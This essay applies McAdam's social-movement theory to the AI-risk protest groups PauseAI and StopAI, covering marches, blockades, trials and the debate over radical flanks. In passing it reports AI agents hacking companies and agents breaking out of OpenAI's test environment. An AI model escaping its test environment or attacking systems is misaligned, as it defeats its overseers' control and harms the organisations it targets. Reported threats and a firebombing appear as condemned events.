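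Political opportunities closed in 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order, the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act, and in August a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. The marches still grew, from under 50 people to about 300 in roughly eight months. Under McAdam's 1982 model, they should have shrunk. His revision fits the growth better, because setbacks can also be threats that prompt protest. The setbacks may also have made working through official channels look less promising, although the alliance with Pull the Plug accounts for much of the increase in February.

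Miller's simpler explanation is that AI keeps improving. He thinks people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve. As AI advances, more people reach their threshold. At first only the most easily alarmed do, but each further advance brings in a larger group than the last. PauseAI UK therefore puts little effort into persuading the public and concentrates on organizing people who are already worried. On this account, threat drives the movement, and organizers determine how much of the resulting concern turns into action.

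### The surge of September 2026

PauseAI UK's campaign grew abruptly in September 2026, whereas Miller's theory predicts fairly steady growth. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners took that estimate to Downing Street. Foot wrote on September 18 that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days, after these warnings and news of AI agents hacking companies. "Suddenly the message clicks", Miller said.

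The Hugging Face break-in and the AI employees' letter had both been public since July, but Foot dates the surge in support to the first half of September, and Miller to the week when Coxon spoke out. Coxon, who had inside knowledge, gave up a job and told the public how frightened researchers were, which made the earlier news easier to believe. AI did not become much more capable that week. McAdam's revised model allows for this delay, because the attribution of threat can come well after the change that prompts it.

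Political openings followed the threat so quickly that the two are hard to separate. On the weekend of September 12, the heads of large AI companies themselves warned about superintelligence, and PauseAI then held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. On September 15, as campaigners stood outside Downing Street, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union conference that the government should "heed the warnings". King Charles met AI leaders that week and described a public "anxiously" seeking reassurance, according to IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders* (2026).

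Three openings that autumn look large enough to count as political opportunities in McAdam's sense, but each has a problem as an explanation of the protests:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. This was a real concession from the movement's targets. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and in November proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. It was partly a control response, offering a smaller version of what the protesters wanted.
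- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. That gave the movement allies in the country where most of the leading companies are. It doesn't explain why the largest march was in London, and the bill has not become law.
- Burnham said on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He spoke nine days after PauseAI's march, so the speech cannot have caused it.

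Threat therefore fits the sequence better than opportunity, though the openings may have helped keep people involved through the autumn. The surge also raised protest turnout less than the sign-ups suggest. Miller had estimated in June that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size about every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 would have become roughly 700 by late November. He had also planned, well before Coxon resigned, to make the next big protest at least twice as large as February's. The surge added a few hundred people beyond that trend if 1,000 marched, and possibly none if Anadolu Ajansı's figure of "hundreds" is right.

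### The allies that crop protesters had

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests compared them with the European campaign against genetically modified crops, which had succeeded against rich companies. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The rise coincided with mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified food. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, and from 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new crops.

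The comparison with campaigners against genetically modified crops was somewhat encouraging for AI protesters. Those campaigners had won without marches of tens of thousands, because small, well-timed protests attracted the press. The main obstacle for AI protesters was a lack of political allies. Green parties sat in several European governments in the late 1990s, but in 2023 few policymakers thought AI might end humanity, and it was unclear whether any of them wanted a pause.

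AI protesters now have some political allies, including a prime minister and members of Congress who are calling for limits. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, because it had not given the AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. The company gave the institute early access to its next major model, though nothing shows that the letter was the reason. That December, three members of Parliament used PauseAI UK's notes in a debate that the group had proposed, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that the group had drafted. These gains are modest, and when PauseAI UK showed a documentary in Parliament, only two members of Parliament and one member of the House of Lords came.

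Two other conditions are worse for PauseAI than the comparison suggested. According to the comparison, AI companies were probably lobbying less than biotechnology firms had, but Leading the Future's opening budget alone was not far short of the $140 million that those firms spent on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Any European government could also keep modified crops out of its own fields, whereas Britain cannot stop training runs in the United States or China. British politicians can therefore offer PauseAI a voice in negotiations but cannot deliver a pause.

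### Why worried people stay home

Many voters were worried about AI and some politicians were sympathetic, but each group was waiting for the other to act. In a 2023 poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, 60 percent of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, but the first PauseAI protest in London that year drew two people. An Australian politician's aide told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support.

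PauseAI's leaders think the movement mainly lacks organization, but they also blame a kind of fatalism, the belief that nobody can stop because other countries never will. This closely resembles McAdam's point that people who see no remedy become resigned. To counter the fatalism, the leaders point to Chinese scientists who have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and argue that a binding treaty would not require any country to stop alone. Miller tells people that they would have to give up less under a pause than under climate policy, because nobody would have to use less energy.

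The software developer who quit his job became hopeful as he joined PauseAI. The recorded talk encouraged him, and meeting other volunteers in Brussels convinced him that he could make a difference. In McAdam's model, cognitive liberation comes before the movement, but in this case an existing organization produced much of it. This suggests that PauseAI's small numbers and the public's fatalism sustained each other.

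The sense of danger spread very quickly in September 2026, but there is much less evidence that people came to believe they could do something about it. "Tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000, so even if everyone at the November march came from that list, at most about one in twenty people on it marched. Distance and other commitments kept some people away, and joining a campaign online takes as little conviction as answering a poll. The newcomers also didn't all share the same worry. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances, such as data centers. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators came to the February march because AI companies were copying their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything".

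## StopAI: blockades, prosecutions and a movement's radical wing

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024 after both were involved in PauseAI, which keeps its protests legal. PauseAI told Transformer for *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* that the two started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal direct action. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), "I kicked them out." StopAI wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence rather than a pause.

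StopAI's members were mostly a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had moved there from Seattle. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami.

### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked a road outside one OpenAI office and the entrance to another in September 2024, and returned to the entrance in October, according to a Stop AI event listing. In the group's best-known blockade, on February 22, 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING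 WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. They refused, and officers cut the chain. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests.

The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can't have hurt OpenAI much or given StopAI the leverage that McAdam looked for in a new tactic. Store owners lost customers every day the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 continued, but StopAI's blockade mainly brought publicity.

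In September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter told Gazetteer SF that he stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down" (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

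StopAI also confronted people who already worried about AI. In February 2025, one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and accused a speaker, the chair of a trust that oversees Anthropic, of being a murderer. In April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. StopAI was insulting the people most likely to agree with it, while civil rights organizers had spent years winning over reluctant ministers.

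### Kirchner's disappearance

In November 2025, Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to money, according to a StopAI statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, whom KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) calls the group's interim leader. StopAI said Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence. It feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees, and warned the authorities and the companies.

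StopAI had scheduled a press conference outside the courthouse on Friday, November 21, before a hearing in the blockade case. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* notes that Kirchner was a listed speaker. He did not appear at the hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The same day, callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company locked down its San Francisco offices. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* reported that police later warned he might be armed. He was still missing in April 2026. The threats remain allegations, and there is no evidence that he attacked anyone at OpenAI.

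StopAI denounced what he had done but said its members still cared about him. PauseAI US said it had not worked with StopAI since the group was founded.

The beliefs of the group's members may help explain the strain. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher and one of its main organizers, said that November that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Kirchner had reportedly grown frustrated that StopAI was achieving too little, too slowly. Someone who expects to die soon may feel desperation rather than the resignation McAdam expected among people who see no remedy. However, Kirchner's own reasons are unknown, and one case can't establish a pattern.

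### From the courtroom to jail

The defendants admitted blocking OpenAI's doors and wanted to use a trial as a platform. They planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The defense would have required evidence that AI was dangerous, and they hoped to get some from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In early November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office handed Altman a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater. The office had already tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December.

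Reichstadter returned to OpenAI on December 4, apparently violating a stay-away order. Police took him to the county jail, where he was held without bond. StopAI later said it had removed both founders from the group in 2025, but Reichstadter spoke at its press conference when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026.

Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. The jury convicted her of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on June 9, 2026, and the court scheduled sentencing for June 22. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* gives the sentence as 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to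 stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge on First Amendment grounds.

It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider a necessity defense. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, testified as an expert witness, so jurors probably heard something about the danger from AI. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that they were not persuaded the danger justified breaking the law. That could mean they rejected the defense, or only that they convicted her.

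Kaufmyn entered jail on August 14. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already been jailed awaiting trial, so Kaufmyn is more accurately the first person known to have received a jail sentence for one.

### Mild repression and a small crowd

These control responses were very mild by the standards of the movement McAdam studied. In Mississippi in the summer of 1964, police made about a thousand arrests of civil rights workers and their supporters, and Klansmen murdered three workers in a single night. Such violence led the federal government to intervene. San Francisco's police offered StopAI a place on the sidewalk, which gave no higher authority a reason to step in.

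The companies mostly kept silent. Pi and colleagues identify six ways institutions resist or deflect demands about AI, including restricting protest, avoiding scrutiny and making strategic concessions. StopAI encountered restrictions on protest in the stay-away orders and avoidance of scrutiny in the fight over Altman's subpoena. AI companies' leaders made concessions in September 2026, but nothing suggests that they were responding to StopAI.

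Prosecution did bring the group publicity. A human rights organization condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment, and its article *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Aamnah Fatima Khan, 2026) reported that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". But StopAI lacked the kind of organizational base that Parks had. Montgomery's Black organizations turned her arrest into a citywide bus boycott within four days. When Kaufmyn announced her sentence at City Hall, about 20 people came, roughly the same number as on the morning her trial began.

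### Who takes the risk

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam used the 1964 Freedom Summer project to study why some people act on a belief when others who share it do not. The project brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. Applicants had filled in long forms about their reasons for applying, the groups they belonged to and their past activism. They also listed people who should receive news of their summer, which let McAdam trace friendships between applicants. He compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew.

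The two groups were about equally committed to civil rights, but those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work and had more ties to other participants, especially close ones. McAdam concluded that belief makes people willing to take part in risky protest, but experience and friends get them to go. His comparison is unusually strong because volunteers filled out the forms before anyone had gone or withdrawn, so they could not revise their motives in hindsight, as people often do in interviews.

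StopAI's core members fit this pattern well. They had lived together, and some had long records of protest from before they took up AI risk. In 2022, Reichstadter had chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge to protest against the end of the constitutional right to abortion. Kaufmyn had protested for decades against nuclear weapons and US policy in Central America before she learned about extinction risk from AI at presentations. McAdam also thought that people with few work and family commitments find risky activism easier. That fits Kaufmyn, who had retired, but Reichstadter had to leave his children behind.

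The study explains participation in the blockades better than it explains the low turnout at the City Hall press conference. Going to a press conference carries almost no risk, so people who believed in the cause did not need close friends or years of experience to attend. Kaufmyn said there had been little time to publicize the event, held on the first day of her trial, because the court had ordered her to appear only the Thursday before. She also thought many people were watching online. But Gazetteer SF, the only news outlet there, found that most StopAI events were poorly attended, so short notice can't be the whole explanation.

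Networks probably still mattered, because people need someone to invite them even to a safe event. Many people in the Bay Area were worried about AI, but StopAI had broken with PauseAI and antagonized effective altruists, the two networks where it could most easily have recruited them. To test this properly, a researcher would need to follow McAdam's method and compare StopAI's members with people who considered joining but decided against it.

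### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates a radical flank effect. It can be positive, if the radicals attract attention and make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

The civil rights movement offers some evidence of a positive effect. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate organizations rose as other Black activists became more militant in the 1960s. McAdam describes donors abandoning the more radical CORE and SNCC in the same years. Donors may have been rewarding moderation, although they could also have been responding to the movement's victories.

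Experiments have found that radical tactics can both help and hurt a movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another faction of the same movement used radical tactics. A faction with radical aims but ordinary tactics had no such effect. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the protesters and their cause. Both findings can be true, because a blockade may make people dislike the blockaders while improving their opinion of a group that only writes to legislators.

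Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* may be an example of the positive effect. In August 2026, the program played a recording of Kaufmyn speaking from jail, then gave a much longer interview to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers and organizes no demonstrations. Leahy's methods were more moderate than StopAI's, but his aims were hardly more moderate, since he wanted governments to make building superintelligence a crime. He might well have been invited anyway, because AI agents had recently broken out of OpenAI's test environment.

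Evidence of harm to moderates comes mainly from violence that neither StopAI nor PauseAI organized. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had briefly joined StopAI's forum and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore, who was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, had to answer questions about a man she did not know. She said PauseAI US was "being really smeared".

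Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about these groups, blamed talk of imminent extinction for radicalizing anxious young people. Her argument applies to PauseAI as much as to StopAI, since both warn of extinction. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can lead to it. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, similarly argued that nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

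The evidence from protest turnout is inconclusive. The London march of about 300 people came three months after the OpenAI lockdown, so the scandal did not stop PauseAI UK from growing, but few Londoners had probably heard of StopAI. Either effect should be stronger in San Francisco. A March 2026 protest there, where Elmore spoke and StopAI took part, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That is more than StopAI attracted alone, but very few for a city with a long history of protest.

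StopAI has since become less radical in its choice of targets. Even before the court ordered Kaufmyn to stay away from OpenAI, the group had begun demonstrating at City Hall because, she said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew socially.
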